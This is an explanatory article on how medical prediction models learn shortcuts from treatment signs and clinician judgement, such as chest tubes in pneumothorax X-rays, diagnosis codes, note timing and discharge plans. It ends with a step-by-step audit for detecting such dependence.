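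Causal estimation addresses this directly, because it changes what the whole model predicts. But it needs data on home treatment that researchers in the 1990s didn't have, and they could not ethically have collected it by sending seriously ill patients home at random. In 1997, Cooper and colleagues suggested randomising the doctors instead. Some would see the model's advice and others wouldn't, but all would make their own decisions. If both groups' patients did equally well, and the doctors who saw the advice sent more patients home, the model would have been useful even without a reliable estimate of anyone's risk at home.

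In 2005, Cooper and colleagues cited a later trial of a similar approach, which involved 1,743 pneumonia patients. In that trial, giving clinicians the output of a mortality model reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients' well-being. The clinicians could still admit a patient whom the model rated as low-risk.

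## Chest tubes and other signs of treatment in medical images

The Pittsburgh pneumonia data didn't show what treatment each patient received, but X-rays sometimes do, and a model can learn to detect the treatment instead of the disease.

The best-known example is pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall, causing part or all of the lung to collapse. According to *Chest X-ray Pneumothorax Segmentation Using EfficientNet-B4 Transfer Learning in a U-Net Architecture* (2025), it usually appears on an X-ray as a sharp dark region along the edge of the lung, without blood vessel markings. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest tube, or chest drain, to let the air out, and the tube can be much easier to see on the X-ray than the air.

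An untreated pneumothorax can be fatal. Taylor, Mielke and Mongan (2018) point out in *Automated detection of moderate and large pneumothorax on frontal chest X-rays* that X-rays can wait in a long queue before a radiologist reads them, so a model could save time by moving likely cases to the front. Patients with a chest tube would gain little from this, because someone has usually already found their pneumothorax.

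### Why most positive X-rays can show a treated patient

A hypothetical patient's first X-ray shows a pneumothorax, and a doctor puts in a chest tube. Staff then X-ray her every day to see whether the lung has expanded again, and five of those images still show some air around the lung. The hospital's archive now holds six positive X-rays of her, and five (83%) include a tube. Treatment can also come before the first follow-up scan. In *Quantitative Measurement of Pneumothorax Using Artificial Intelligence Management Model and Clinical Application*, 67 of 96 patients already had a tube when they had a CT scan to follow up their first X-ray.

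Suppose an archive has 1,000 positive X-rays, 800 of which show a tube, and 10,000 negative ones, 500 of which also show one. Negative X-rays can show a tube because it can stay in after the lung has recovered, and because doctors also use tubes to drain fluid. A model that detects only tubes has a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 95% and an AUROC of 0.875. Of its 1,300 alerts, 800 are correct, a positive predictive value of 62%. But all 800 correct alerts are for patients who already have a tube, and the model misses all 200 positive X-rays without one.

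### The chest-tube study

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar pattern in a real model, a publicly available neural network for CXR-14, which is a collection of 112,120 frontal chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist looked through the network's mistakes and found that many of the pneumothorax cases it had missed had no chest tube. Oakden-Rayner, who is a radiologist, then labelled the test images by whether they showed a tube, and found one in 80% of the images positive for pneumothorax.

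| Pneumothorax images | AUROC | Sensitivity at 50% specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | 94% | Not reported |
| With a tube | 0.94 | 99% | 0.90 |
| Without a tube | 0.77 | 85% | 0.60 |

At a threshold that gave false alarms on half of the negative images, the network missed 1% of cases with a tube and 15% of cases without one.

This is called hidden stratification. A dataset contains unlabelled subgroups, and a model's good average performance can hide poor performance on one of them. Testing the model on a random sample held out from the dataset doesn't reveal the problem, because the sample contains the same large share of treated patients.

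The share of treated patients is uncertain. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) used tube labels from non-experts and counted tubes in 1,692 of the 2,665 positive images (63%) in the collection's official test set. If Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared both groups with the same negative images, the overall AUROC should be the weighted average of 0.94 and 0.77. That average is 0.91 with an 80% share and 0.88 with a 63% share, so the reported 0.87 fits the lower share better. The studies may have used different test images, but treated patients are the majority at either share.

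Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried to find the subgroup automatically. They clustered the positive images by the network's internal features, then compared clusters with high and low error rates. Tubes appeared in 17% of images in the high-error cluster and 84% in the low-error cluster, a difference that would have given a reviewer a strong hint.

The same method failed on a collection of bone X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal". A network trained on those labels had an AUROC of 0.91 overall, 0.98 for images with metalwork such as surgical implants, and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. The network was right to flag metalwork, which counts as abnormal, but detecting old repairs well is weak evidence that it can find new disease. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that many methods for improving a model's weakest subgroup assume that developers already know which subgroups matter,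 and proposes a way to look for them when subgroup labels are missing.

### Does the gap prove that the model uses the tube?

A lower AUROC for untreated patients doesn't prove that a model relies on chest tubes, because even a model that ignored tubes might do worse on these patients. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues acknowledge that small, untreated pneumothoraces are subtle enough for radiologists to miss, which may exaggerate the gap between treated and untreated patients.

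An outside test of CheXNet, the design that their network reproduced, suggests that pneumothorax size isn't the whole explanation. In *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, researchers grouped X-rays by size. CheXNet did poorly in every size group when patients had no tube, and notably better as the share of patients with tubes increased.

The choice of negative images also matters. In the invented archive, the model that detects only tubes would get very different AUROCs depending on the comparison:

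| Positive images | Negative images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| With a tube | All | 0.975 |
| Without a tube | All | 0.475 |
| With a tube | With a tube | 0.5 |
| Without a tube | Without a tube | 0.5 |
| With a tube | Without a tube | 1 |
| Without a tube | With a tube | 0 |

Comparing images only within the same tube group shows whether a model can recognise a pneumothorax without help from the tube. This model scores 0.5 in both groups, so comparing the two scores doesn't reveal its dependence on the tube. The last two rows test dependence better, because the tube points to the right answer in one and the wrong answer in the other.

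### A commercial model that held up

Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, tested Annalise CXR, a commercial model trained to recognise 124 findings on chest X-rays. The model didn't show this weakness. The test covered 2,557 X-ray studies from Australian clinics and a public US dataset. Three chest radiologists labelled each study, with access to the patient's earlier and later images and any CT reports. They labelled simple pneumothorax separately from tension pneumothorax, in which the structures in the middle of the chest shift towards the opposite lung.

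| Studies | Simple pneumothorax: cases | AUROC | Tension pneumothorax: cases | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 166 | 0.981 | 49 | 0.997 |
| No chest tube | 65 | 0.986 | 39 | 0.998 |
| Patient not upright | 64 | 0.968 | 19 | 0.995 |

The second row excludes every study with a tube, whether or not it showed a pneumothorax, so the model must have used something other than tubes to reach 0.986. This is the result that matters most for finding untreated patients, but it doesn't show how often a tube causes a false alarm.

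Seah and colleagues credit the detailed training labels, which included chest tubes as a separate finding. As circumstantial evidence, they note that the model's AUROC fell most for patients who weren't upright, the only subgroup in the study without a training label. But a pneumothorax is also harder to see when a patient is lying down. The study didn't compare the model with one trained without tube labels, so it can't show how much those labels helped.

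A model trained with tube labels can still use tubes to predict pneumothorax. A tube lowers the best attainable error only if it adds information to the rest of the image. If the lung makes the answer clear and the pneumothorax labels are accurate, the tube adds very little, so training is less likely to make the model rely on it. Seah and colleagues acknowledge that the model's high accuracy may have contributed to its resilience, and suggest that a model may rely more on associated features when a condition is harder to see.

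Annalise.ai, the model's vendor, funded the study. Nine of the eleven authors worked for the company or were on secondment to it, including one of the three radiologists who labelled the test images. Oakden-Rayner was one of the two authors who declared no competing interests. The test images came from the same population as the training images, so the model's resilience at other hospitals still needed independent testing.

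### Large pretrained models

Many newer models start from a large network already trained on medical images, often paired with radiology reports. In 2025, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues tested six such models in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*. Each compared an X-ray with two short phrases, one naming the disease and the other indicating no findings, and based its prediction on which phrase matched more closely.

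Five of the six models scored higher when all the pneumothorax patients had tubes than when none did, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a version of the area under the precision-recall curve that adjusts for how common the disease is. The exception, CXR-CLIP, had an AUROC of only 0.45 for pneumothorax on another dataset, so it had little accuracy to lose. Untreated cases may also have been harder to see in this test.

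Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, tested dependence more directly. They built a training set in which 75% of positive images had a tube and 75% of negative images didn't. They measured AUROC separately on images where the presence or absence of a tube matched the diagnosis and images where it didn't, as in the last two rows of the table for the invented archive. They trained only a small classifier on top of each of two pretrained models, MedSigLIP and MedImageInsight, but retrained the whole of a third network, DenseNet.

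| Model | Tube agrees | Tube misleads | Tube agrees, after correction | Tube misleads, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 0.995 | 0.226 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MedSigLIP | 0.893 | 0.568 | 0.757 | 0.874 |
| MedImageInsight | 0.898 | 0.642 | 0.730 | 0.893 |

When DenseNet compared an untreated patient who had a pneumothorax with a patient who had a tube but no pneumothorax, it gave the wrong patient the higher score about 77% of the time. The pretrained models made this mistake less often, but they were only modestly better than chance when the tube was misleading. The test set had just 100 images, so these figures are imprecise. The researchers created the imbalance on purpose, although it isn't far from the shares of treated patients in CXR-14.

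Pedersen and colleagues found a much smaller gap for MedCLIP, one of the five models that had done better on images with tubes in Sourget and colleagues' study. A simple classifier trained on MedCLIP's features had an AUROC of 0.840 for images with tubes and 0.812 for those without. This is weak evidence that the model ignores tubes, because the researchers appear to have compared images within each tube group, where even a model that detects only tubes would show no gap. They also relied on another model's tube labels for the negative images. When they checked five of these images, three labelled as having no tube did have one.

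### Ways to reduce the dependence

Developers can mark where a disease appears in a model's training images. For *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, researchers marked the edge of the collapsed lung in some of their training images, then tested the model on 3,062 X-rays of patients lying down, 760 of whom had a pneumothorax. The model had an AUROC of 0.877 and depended significantly less on tubes than established models trained without such markings, whose AUROCs were at most 0.778. The new model also differed in its design and training data, so the markings may not account for the whole improvement.

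Another option is to leave out images with tubes. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* took this approach, used boxes drawn around the pneumothoraces, and reported AUROCs above 0.94. A model developed this way can't learn that a tube means pneumothorax, but its developers won't know how it will behave when a patient has a tube.

In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues, 2026), a clinician warned an AI coding agent that a model might use chest tubes as a shortcut for detecting pneumothorax. The agent trained a tube detector on a small annotated dataset and used it to label tubes in the CXR-14 images. It then trained a pneumothorax model on a balanced mix of cases with and without tubes, and penalised the model for retaining information about tubes.

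The correlation between the model's predictions and the presence of a tube, after adjustment, fell from 0.53 to 0.07. The share of false alarms that involved a tube fell from 40% to 19%, close to the 16% expected if tubes made no difference. For patients without tubes, AUROC rose in all five test cohorts. At a hospital in Nagoya, Japan, it rose from 0.701 to 0.898. These gains suggest that the subtlety of untreated cases doesn't fully explain why ordinary models miss them.

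The corrected model still missed about a third of pneumothoraces in patients without tubes at its default threshold. Its evaluation also depended on the tube detector, which was 97.1% accurate on annotated images. But according to Pedersen and colleagues, that dataset covers only patients with pneumothorax. The detector's accuracy on other patients is therefore less certain.

Kina and Petersen's correction doesn't require retraining the network. It adjusts the model's scores separately for images with and without tubes, as if pneumothorax were equally common in both groups. If π is the share of positive images in a group and the target share is 50%, the adjustment is

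corrected odds = predicted odds × (1 − π) / π.

In a hypothetical training set where 75% of images with tubes and 25% of those without are positive, a predicted probability of 75% for a patient with a tube would drop to 50%. A prediction of 40% for a patient without a tube would rise to 67%, and that patient would move ahead in the queue.

The correction seems to have gone too far for the two pretrained models, since they became more accurate when the tube was misleading than when it agreed with the diagnosis. The method also requires a person or another model to check whether each new image contains a tube.

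### Ink marks and urgent scans

A chest tube usually means that a doctor has already made a diagnosis and started treatment. Other signs of medical attention appear earlier, when a doctor only suspects a disease and a second opinion could still change the patient's care.

Skin doctors sometimes mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before surgery. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) examined how this ink affected a melanoma model approved as a medical device in Europe. According to Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis* (2019), the ink raised the model's melanoma scores and significantly lowered its specificity, which means the model gave more false alarms for harmless moles.

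Such a model could have learned to associate ink with cancer if doctors mark dangerous-looking moles more often, a possibility that *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* raises. Suppose ink appears beside 60% of the melanomas in a training set and 20% of the harmless moles. If ink is unrelated to the other features the model uses within each group, its presence triples the odds of melanoma and its absence halves them. When a model that ignored ink would put a mole's risk at 20%, this model would put it at 43% with ink beside the mole and 11% without. The doctor who drew the mark learns nothing new from the ink, and the higher score could lead to unnecessary surgery.

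A model can use how staff took an X-ray to predict hip fractures. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Badgeley and colleagues in which a network predicted fractures using confounding patient and healthcare variables. Such variables include the scanner and the urgency of the order. A network can detect some of them from the image alone, because different scanners can leave different patterns of noise.

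An urgent order is evidence of a fracture, but a doctor may count it twice. Suppose 10% of all hip X-rays show a fracture, compared with 40% of urgent ones. Urgency then multiplies the odds by six. If an urgent X-ray gives no visual evidence either way, a model that has learned to recognise urgent scans will still predict 40%. A doctor who already puts the risk at 40% because of the patient's symptoms might assume that the model found its evidence in the bone. If she then multiplies her own odds by six, she will conclude that the risk is 80%. A program that only decides which X-ray a radiologist reads first can use urgency more safely, as long as the queue doesn't already account for it.

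## What notes and diagnosis codes reveal about the outcome

Notes and diagnosis codes give a model more direct evidence of what a doctor thought than a chest tube or an urgent scan does. A code may record that a patient became brain dead, and a surgeon may predict in a note that a patient will go home tomorrow. To judge a model that uses such text, we need to know when other staff could first see it and what the hospital wants the prediction for.

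| Text | When others can see it | What it can reveal | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing code | After discharge | What happened during the stay | Temporal leakage |
| Note dated by the doctor's visit | When the doctor signs it, often hours later | Anything that happened before the signature | Temporal leakage, if the dataset uses the earlier time |
| Entry on the problem list (the running list of a patient's diagnoses) | When a doctor adds it | A diagnosis that staff have made or suspect | Depends on whether the system stored the time of entry |
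| Note signed before the prediction time | Already visible | What staff plan or fear | Judgement dependence |

### When hospitals finalise diagnosis codes

US hospitals bill for a patient's diagnoses with codes from the International Classification of Diseases. According to the *diagnoses_icd* documentation page for the research database MIMIC-IV, trained staff choose these diagnoses by reading signed notes, and the hospital bills for them at discharge.

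Doctors may finish those notes after the patient leaves. Banner Health, a US hospital group, requires an admission note within 24 hours but allows seven days after discharge for the discharge summary. Doctors then have up to seven days to answer a coder's question. The Code of Federal Regulations (2015) gave hospitals 30 days after discharge to complete the record, including the final diagnosis.

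Some datasets mark which conditions were present on admission, but this mark doesn't reliably identify the codes that are safe to use, because coders add it after they have chosen the codes. If a patient arrives with unexplained abdominal pain that turns out to be appendicitis, a coder can mark the appendicitis as present on admission even though nobody in the emergency department knew about it.

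A diagnosis code doesn't always mean that doctors confirmed the disease. RACmonitor's *Don’t be Uncertain about Uncertain Diagnoses* quotes the official US guidelines, under which hospitals code an inpatient's diagnosis as established if doctors still call it "probable" or "suspected" at discharge. This uncertainty can affect a model's labels as well as its inputs. Epic's first sepsis model, for example, used billing codes as labels, and some of those codes may have recorded only a suspicion.

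### Predicting death from codes alone

In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues tested how well these codes predict death. They used MIMIC-IV, which covers emergency and intensive care patients at one Boston hospital from 2008 to 2019. The data included 422,534 admissions of 180,640 patients, and about 2% of the admissions ended in death. (The paper gives 8,417 deaths in its results and 8,573 in its abstract.) The models received only the diagnosis codes from the admission whose outcome they were predicting.

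The AUROC was 0.976 for logistic regression, 0.973 for boosted trees and 0.971 for a random forest. These models outperformed published ones that also used many other parts of the record.

In the logistic regression, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by 220, brain death by 113 and an encounter for palliative care by 98. Multiplying the odds by 98 would raise a patient's risk from the average 2% to about 67%. The figure for brain death is very imprecise (95% confidence interval 13 to 948), but that code records the outcome itself, because a person who is brain dead has died.

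The two tree-based models relied heavily on codes that record what staff expected. The random forest's most important inputs were palliative care and do-not-resuscitate status, the latter meaning that staff won't try to restart the patient's heart. Do-not-resuscitate status also ranked first for the boosted trees, whose top 20 inputs included a code for a procedure that didn't go ahead because the patient decided against it. A model given a do-not-resuscitate order at the time a doctor wrote it would have judgement dependence. These models also had temporal leakage, because they used codes finalised after discharge.

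One of the 20 codes that the boosted trees used most was for a superficial injury to the cornea. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians document minor problems when a patient is stable, so the code signals low risk. That is a guess, because the importance measure shows how much a model used a code but not whether the code raised or lowered the predicted risk. Scratched corneas are also a hazard for heavily sedated patients, whose eyes may not close fully.

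An AUROC of 0.97 doesn't show how much of the accuracy came from hindsight. Staff know some diagnoses, such as burns or a broken limb, soon after a patient arrives, and a live model could use them if it had a source with reliable timestamps. MIMIC-IV has no timestamps for its codes and stores only the final set, so the researchers couldn't compare these models with one that used only the diagnoses known on the first day.

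Ramadan and colleagues also reviewed 100 prediction studies that used MIMIC-IV or its predecessor, MIMIC-III, choosing those with the most citations per year. Of the 92 that predicted something during the same admission, 37 (40.2%) used diagnosis codes as inputs, although the documentation for both databases warns against this. They didn't estimate how much the codes had inflated each study's results. They suspect that the problem is at least as common in private hospital datasets, but acknowledge that they have no direct evidence.

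Researchers are still using codes this way. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, published in the same month, predicts death in hospital from each admission's diagnosis and procedure codes. It studies how changes in data over time affect models, so the leakage matters less than it would in a bedside tool, but the paper's accuracy figures don't apply to patients who are still in the hospital.

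Codes from earlier admissions are safer to use and can identify patients with long-term conditions such as diabetes. Developers still need to check that nobody revised those codes later in a dispute with an insurer.

### When a note becomes visible

A note can have several times attached to it, including when the doctor saw the patient, started writing and signed. *Using voice to create inpatient progress notes* (Payne, Alonso and colleagues, 2018) found that when doctors at two Seattle teaching hospitals typed their notes as usual, a median of 190 minutes passed between the visit and when others could read the note. *Writing Practices Associated With Electronic Progress Notes* (Payne, Keller and colleagues, 2021) examined 4,938 notes from the same hospitals and found that doctors signed 29% of them after 4 pm. Until a doctor signed a note, only its author could see it.

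Suppose a doctor starts a note about a patient at 9.40 am. At noon the patient collapses and goes to intensive care. The doctor adds this to the note and signs it at 12.50 pm. If the dataset dates the note 9.40 am, the input for a prediction supposedly made at 10 am can include the transfer, and a simple timestamp check won't detect the error.

Ramadan and colleagues recommend using the time when the system stored each piece of information. That would make this note available from 12.50 pm. The storage time doesn't help if the doctor signs a note at 10 am and changes it at noon, unless the database also keeps the earlier version.

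Copying text causes the opposite problem by giving old information a new timestamp. In the 2021 Seattle study, the median note was 66% similar to the previous day's note on the same patient. One note included a plan to operate "today", although surgeons had operated the day before, so a model would treat the old plan as new.

It is hard to count how often a system uses hindsight from text. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), an audit of clinical AI systems' decisions, counts only explicit reliance on later evidence and treats the result as a lower bound.

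### Words that anticipate death

Notes from the last days of a patient's life often mention comfort care, limits on treatment or a meeting with the family. Martin-Loeches and Cai (2026), in *From Sentiment to Signal*, call this outcome-adjacent language and consider it the main source of leakage in models trained on intensive care notes. They argue that this language reflects a decision staff have already made, so a model that detects it has learned nothing that could help change the outcome.

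That is true of a comfort-care order but less clearly true of the other phrases. Doctors may arrange a family meeting while they are still unsure whether treatment will work. A request for a specialist's opinion also shows concern or uncertainty. The request can enter the record well before the specialist's answer. Banner Health, for example, allows 24 hours for the report. A model can therefore learn that a doctor asked for help before the specialist has answered.

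Comfort-care orders can also change the outcome. Suppose 100 patients are so ill that 80 would die even with full treatment. Staff stop life support for 50, all of whom die. If the other 50 are equally ill, 40 die despite treatment. The records then contain 90 deaths, so a model would predict a 90% risk for such patients, although their risk under full treatment is 80%. Among patients with a comfort-care order, the recorded risk is 100%. Stopping treatment makes patients look more certain to die, whereas treatment in the pneumonia data may have made patients with asthma look safer than they were. A doctor who used the model to decide whether to continue treatment would be relying partly on earlier decisions to stop.

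Staff forecasts contain useful information. Martin-Loeches and Cai cite a study of 303 critically ill patients in which doctors predicted death within six months with an AUROC of 0.76, or 0.90 when they felt confident. Adding doctors' and nurses' predictions to a model that used objective measurements made it significantly more accurate.

The emotional tone of notes seems to add much less. In a study of 27,477 intensive care patients, adding the average tone of nursing notes to a standard severity score raised the AUROC from 0.809 to 0.819. Another study of 41,283 hospital stays tested six measures of tone, and none improved early prediction of death. Tone is also easy to misread, because a reassuring phrase like "patient comfortable" may describe someone who is dying.

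Martin-Loeches and Cai contrast these results with a sepsis model that had an AUROC of 0.95 and took 73% of its inputs from notes. They conclude that notes are valuable when a model uses them to identify something happening now. But the 73% figure doesn't measure how much the notes contributed to the model's accuracy, and notes can include an infection that a doctor already suspects. The result therefore doesn't show that notes reveal sepsis before staff recognise it.

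Martin-Loeches and Cai recommend repeating the analysis without the last 24 hours of each stay, and again without the last 48, to estimate how much a model depends on end-of-life language. A large drop in accuracy would be a warning sign but not proof of leakage, because those hours also contain real signs of decline. A hospital couldn't exclude the final hours for current patients, because nobody knows when their stays will end. Martin-Loeches and Cai therefore prefer to remove specific passages and to report results both with and without the final hours.

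### Removing discharge plans from notes

Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, tried to stop a model from relying on staff's written plans. The model predicted whether patients would go home the day after elective spine surgery. The data covered 1,956 stays at one academic hospital, and in 438 of them (22%) the patient went home the next day. The same team reported similar work earlier that year in *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints*. The two papers appear to use the same patients and give the same before-and-after results for notes, so they count as one piece of evidence.

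The researchers trained BioClinicalBERT, a language model developed on clinical text, to predict discharge from the notes. They then used a method called SHAP to estimate how much each word contributed to the predictions. "Discharge" and its abbreviation "dc" were among the most influential words, even though they had filtered the notes by timestamp.

Next, they blanked out words in the training notes that were both highly influential and on a list of discharge-related terms, then trained the same kind of model again. A third model used only structured data, such as procedure codes and demographic details, instead of notes.

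| Model | AUROC | Next-day discharges found | Positive predictive value | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original notes | 0.88 | 68% | 61% | 0.093 |
| Notes with discharge words removed in training | 0.85 | 57% | 66% | 0.071 |
| Structured data only | 0.95 | 62% | 69% | 0.042 |

In a test set with 88 patients who went home the next day, as in the earlier paper, the original model would find about 60 of them and wrongly flag 38 others. The retrained model would find about 50 and wrongly flag 26, and its probabilities are closer to what happened. With so few discharges, some of the 0.03 drop in AUROC could be due to chance.

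Masking left much of the information about the surgeons' plans in place, so the small drop doesn't show that the original model hardly used those plans. In Cho and colleagues' example, "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled" loses only the word "tomorrow". The remaining words still suggest that the patient will leave soon, and the researchers acknowledge that a model may infer the missing word. They also masked only the training notes, so the accuracy of 0.85 was measured on notes that still contained discharge language. They didn't try removing random words, which would have shown whether the choice of words mattered.

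The earlier paper also reports that when the team combined masked notes with structured data, three of the four models it tested stopped predicting next-day discharge for anyone at the usual 50% threshold, though they still ranked patients well. This may be due to the mix of patients rather than the masking. The three models were right 96% of the time while always predicting "no discharge", so 96% of patients in that test must have stayed. In the comparison without masking, only 78% stayed (243 of 313), so the two tests seem to have used different mixes of patients. When only 4% of patients go home the next day, a model would give few of them a probability above 50% even if it had lost no information.

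The choice of notes could have caused another leak. For patients who went home the day after surgery, the team kept only notes from the day of surgery. For those who stayed longer, it removed notes from the day before discharge onwards. As described, this rule would keep notes from days one to three for a patient who left on day five. Any mention of a second night in hospital would reveal that the patient had stayed longer, even if the notes contained no discharge-related words. Lasko and colleagues warn about this kind of leak, in which the outcome determines how much of the record a model receives, as it did in Duke's sepsis model. Giving the model only notes from the day of surgery for every patient would prevent it.

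### When a model can use a written plan

Cho and colleagues concede that some of the language they removed was legitimate planning. If a surgeon wrote and signed a plan before the prediction time, a live model could read it, so using it wouldn't give the model information from the future. Whether the model should use the plan depends on the decision the prediction will inform.

A bed manager who wants to know how many beds will be free tomorrow doesn't need an independent opinion on each patient. If surgeons write that 40 patients will probably go home, and 80% of such patients have left on time in the past, the manager can expect about 32 free beds from this group. A model can save time by reading every note and learning how often "probably" is right. Removing the surgeons' plans from the model's data would discard some of the best evidence available.

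If such a model ran at 4 pm in the Seattle hospitals, it would miss the 29% of notes that doctors signed later, so its developers should leave those notes out when they test it. They would also need to retest it if doctors changed how they wrote notes. Martin-Loeches and Cai point out that software that drafts or summarises notes is already changing the text that models receive.

The same plan is much less useful for deciding whether a patient is well enough to leave. The surgeon makes that decision, so a model that uses the surgeon's plan may only repeat it. If the surgeon is too optimistic, the model's predictions will be too. To provide a second opinion, a model would need to use evidence such as pain, mobility and vital signs, and predict something other than the surgeon's decision, such as whether the patient has to come back.

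Written concerns also can't help a model warn staff about a decline that nobody has noticed, because nobody has written about it. Notes may even make an alert less likely. If a doctor copies yesterday's "doing well" into today's note, a model that relies on the text may give a lower risk score to a patient who is getting worse.

Martin-Loeches and Cai propose using notes differently for this purpose. One model would estimate the risk of deterioration from measurements and other structured data, and a second would estimate the risk of the same event from notes, with copied-in measurements removed. The system would then calculate the difference between their log-odds:

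D = log-odds(risk from measurements) − log-odds(risk from notes).

If the estimated risk is 30% from the measurements and 10% from the notes, D is −0.85 − (−2.20) = 1.35. A positive value means the patient's measurements look worse than the staff's written assessment, so someone should check the patient again. A negative value means staff are more worried than the measurements alone would justify.

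Martin-Loeches and Cai haven't tested this proposal on patients. A positive value could mean that staff have missed something, but it could also mean that they are busy treating the patient and haven't updated the notes, or that a sensor is faulty. The choice of event also matters, because if the models predict when staff will start a drug to raise blood pressure, the notes may show that staff already plan to start it. Martin-Loeches and Cai therefore prefer events that staff can't create by writing about them, such as a sustained fall in blood pressure.

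## How to test whether a model depends on expert judgement

Hospitals can use their own past records to test whether a model depends on expert judgement. Every test misses something, so the audit below combines eight tests. Only step 4 requires retraining the model itself, which may be impossible with a vendor's product.

Auditors first need to write down who will use the predictions, at what point in a patient's care, and for what decision. A model can reasonably rely on culture orders if it ranks patients already under investigation, but not if it is meant to find patients nobody is worried about.

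| Step | What auditors need | What they learn | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rebuild the record at prediction time | Entry times and old versions of entries | Which inputs weren't visible yet | Visible orders that reflect suspicion |
| 2. Trace why each input exists | Notes, protocols and staff to ask | Which inputs come from routine, protocol or suspicion | Reasons nobody recorded or remembers |
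| 3. Train a model on actions alone | Orders, treatments and their times | How well actions predict without measurements | Whether the audited model uses them |
| 4. Remove the actions and retrain | The original training data | Accuracy without recorded actions | Judgement that remains in measurements and gaps |
| 5. Score only early predictions | Stored scores and a recognition proxy | Accuracy before recorded suspicion | Suspicion that nobody recorded |
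| 6. Compare patients with and without the action | Scores, actions and outcomes | Accuracy where the action is missing or misleading | Differences in how ill the groups are |
| 7. Inspect risk curves | A readable model of the same records | Where treatment may have changed the risk | Treatment that increases gradually with risk |
| 8. Test at another hospital | The unchanged model and outside records | Accuracy under different habits | Habits that both hospitals share |

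### What staff could see, and why it was there

For step 1, auditors take a random sample of past predictions and rebuild the record as staff could have seen it when the model made each one. For each entry, Yang and colleagues distinguish when staff collected the sample or observation, when the result existed and when it became available to clinicians. Suppose a nurse draws blood at 8 am, the laboratory finishes the test at 9.10 and the result appears on the ward's screens at 9.25. A model that runs at 9 am can use the fact that the test was ordered, but not its result.

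The auditors then run the model on the rebuilt records and compare its scores with those from the original evaluation. If the scores differ, the original evaluation probably used information that the model wouldn't have in live use. This check needs a database that keeps old versions of entries, because a corrected result can overwrite the one that doctors saw. Research databases can make the check harder. *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database* warns that shifting each patient's dates to protect privacy can obscure the accidental use of later information.

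Some information that leaks the outcome has no timestamp. Lasko and colleagues describe datasets whose creators collect mostly positive cases from one source and mostly negative cases from another, then number the patients in sequence. A model can learn to predict disease from the patient number, so auditors need to check administrative columns too.

In step 2, auditors sort the most important inputs by why they exist. They can read the notes written around the time of a sample of orders and ask the staff who placed the orders. The software's labels aren't enough to determine why an order was placed. At the University of Michigan, 38% of the lactate orders for septic patients came from an order set, a prepared bundle of orders, according to Kamran and colleagues. A doctor might choose a sepsis bundle because she strongly suspects sepsis, or an admission bundle because every patient gets one.

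Statistical analysis of the records can't replace this work, as Yang and colleagues show with two constructed cases. In the first, clinicians recognise every patient with the condition and order a test for them. In the second, clinicians' beliefs are no better than guesses, but an automatic process orders the same tests in response to the patients' condition. Both cases produce identical records and identical models, but only the first model depends on clinicians' judgement.

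### Models with and without the actions

For step 3, auditors train a new model on orders, treatments and their timing, leaving out every test result and vital sign. They should use the same patients, prediction times and outcome as the model they are auditing. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues' comparison of hospital bills with full records didn't do this, which made the gap between the models hard to interpret.

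Step 4 is to remove the actions from the original model's inputs and train it again. Blanking out the actions in the finished model isn't an adequate substitute. If every patient in intensive care has no recorded treatment, the model receives combinations of inputs that were absent from its training data, and its errors may result from those unfamiliar combinations.

Suppose the auditors get these results:

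| Inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Age, sex and existing illnesses | 0.62 |
| The same, plus measurements | 0.76 |
| The same, plus actions | 0.80 |
| All of these | 0.84 |

Removing the doctors' actions from the full model lowers the AUROC by 0.08, from 0.84 to 0.76. Adding them to a model that uses only the basic details raises it by 0.18, from 0.62 to 0.80. The two changes differ in size because actions and measurements contain much of the same information. Neither measures the contribution of judgement alone, since doctors also place some orders by routine and others in response to measurements the model already has.

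Even the 0.76 may depend partly on judgement, because informative presence remains. Auditors can look for traces of judgement by training another model to predict the removed actions from the remaining inputs. If it succeeds, they should check which inputs it relies on. Reliance on gaps and measurement times suggests that judgement remains, but a value such as low blood pressure may be the reason for the order.

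### Accuracy before anyone acted

Step 5 counts only predictions made before a recognition proxy. Kamran and colleagues used this method to show that the first Epic sepsis model ranked patients no better than chance before doctors' first orders. The choice of proxy matters, so auditors should choose one in advance and repeat the analysis with others. Yang and colleagues list four kinds, with examples from surgery:

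| Proxy | Example | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Written suspicion | "Suspected bile leak" in a ward-round note | Doctors may write it late or not at all |
| Investigation | An unplanned scan or drain-fluid test | It may be routine screening |
| Treatment | Antibiotics or another operation | Doctors have already made a decision |
| Formal documentation | A diagnosis code or complication grade | It can come days after the first concern |

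Auditors also need a rule for patients who have no proxy event. For patients without an order, Wong and colleagues used the time when they met the sepsis criteria. Dropping them would have removed the people an early warning might help most.

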